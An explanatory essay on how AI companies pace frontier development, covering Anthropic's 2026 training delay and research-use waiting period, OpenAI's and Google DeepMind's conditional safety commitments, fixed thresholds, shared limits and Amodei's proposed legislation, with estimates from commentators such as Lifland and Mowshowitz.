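On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if necessary.

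Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Constantin says that the pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests and answers, and that it has already delayed some launches. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had moved in earlier months.

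The third measure is the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for research aimed at improving future ones. Amodei called it an experiment and said the wait might get longer. It applies to any model that "advances the frontier", which could mean improving on all companies' models or only on Anthropic's own previous best. The wait would depend on rivals only under the first reading, because Anthropic could then skip it by deciding that a competitor already had a better model.

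The reasons for these measures concern Anthropic's own safeguards, not its rank. OpenAI's training delay in September was also unrelated to rank, since OpenAI was responding to a security incident. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its own delay. Neither company had to establish that it was ahead before it stopped.

The 14-day delay in pretraining may slow progress by much less than 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the delay throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

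These estimates measure only lost time, but Amodei's stated aim was better security and alignment. Spending six weeks protecting a model's weights could be valuable even if doing so barely slowed research.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose something as serious as using such a public statement as cover for racing. An embedded evaluator could settle this by comparing the original training schedule with how the company actually used its computers.

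In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that embedded evaluators were the only part of "pacing the frontier" that the company would carry out alone. The November measures went further. A company may therefore delay even when no commitment requires it to, and Anthropic had said in April that it was free to do so. But a company can end a voluntary delay at any time, so a rival deciding whether to slow down too can't count on the delay lasting.

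### OpenAI's and Google's conditions

OpenAI made a very different promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

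The Charter sets out what OpenAI promises to do if it is behind, and Appendix A sets out what Anthropic promises to do if it is ahead. In principle, if everyone agreed that Anthropic was well ahead and sufficiently careful, Anthropic would pause to make its model safe and OpenAI would help instead of trying to overtake it.

If the ranking is uncertain, both promises may fail to take effect. Anthropic can say that it lacks clear evidence of a lead, OpenAI can say that Anthropic is no closer to success than OpenAI is, and both could be honest. OpenAI would also have to judge whether its rival's values and safety practices were good enough, which is hard for a competitor to do fairly. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 70% chance that a rival was close enough, a 50% chance that it was ahead, and a 60% chance that it was careful enough. If these were independent, the chance that the rival met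 all three conditions would be only 21%.

Other conditions allow a company to do less because of what its rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy for severe risks, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

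This condition is easier to check than Anthropic's because it depends on a release. Outsiders can test a released system and see some of its safeguards, but they usually can't see what a rival will "soon" develop. However, the clause may encourage companies to lower their safeguards toward those of the least careful developer. If each company accepts 90% of the safeguards of the one before it, the fifth company will have about 66% of the first company's safeguards. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits this decline only if OpenAI can compare the two sets of safeguards accurately.

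Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 warned that one developer's security measures would be worth much less if others did not adopt them, and said that DeepMind's own use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition gives DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI, because it names no particular event and sets no minimum level of protection.

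### Rules that apply whoever leads

Under a fixed threshold, a company promises not to train or deploy a model above a certain level of danger without certain safeguards, so it has to assess only its own model and not its rivals'. Anthropic's policy worked roughly this way until 2026 and led to stronger protections against the misuse of biology. According to Anthropic, it also helped persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

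Fixed thresholds still require difficult measurements. Anthropic and METR could not tell whether AI had sped up research by slightly less or slightly more than a factor of two. One remedy is to use several thresholds, with light duties at the lowest and heavier ones above it, so that a small error never makes the difference between doing nothing and stopping completely. Anthropic suggests in its current policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible. Even then, a company that is alone in keeping its promise can lose its position to a rival that made none, which was a main reason for the 2026 rewrite.

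Common limits, such as OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss, are meant to solve that problem by applying the same rule to every developer. The leader would reach the limit first and stop there while others caught up, but nobody would have to identify the leader in advance. Companies unsure of their own positions might accept such a limit more readily, because each might be the one that gained time to catch up. A company that wrongly believed it was far ahead would have more reason to refuse.

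Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. If a company produced a new model every 60 days, and each depended entirely on help from the last, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and a 75-day wait to 135. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the older model. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland calls such a wait helpful but too short.

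Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. An inspector could enforce a limit on computing power without judging whether each model was safe, but would have to distinguish computers doing research from those serving customers. Better methods would also let companies make more progress within the same limit. Blocking unsafe models addresses the danger more directly, but it depends on disputed risk assessments.

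Companies may not keep a voluntary limit once it becomes expensive, so Amodei wants Congress to legislate. Under the proposal, every frontier company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the company's safety practices. The government could block releases and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic's policy likewise suggests that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

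Lifland supports the tests, the evaluators and the power to block models, but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still weak. A law would at least move those judgments away from companies that profit from the result. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that liability alone would give companies the right incentives. Liability, like a fixed threshold, applies to a company regardless of how it ranks against its rivals.

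EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development, because rules that stop dangerous releases may not be enough if research itself moves too fast.

Under a US law, American companies would not have to judge which of them leads, but the government would still have to decide how much delay it could accept relative to China. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it can also slow China through measures such as export controls on chips.

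Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. The US would need a good estimate of its lead to know how slowly it could go.
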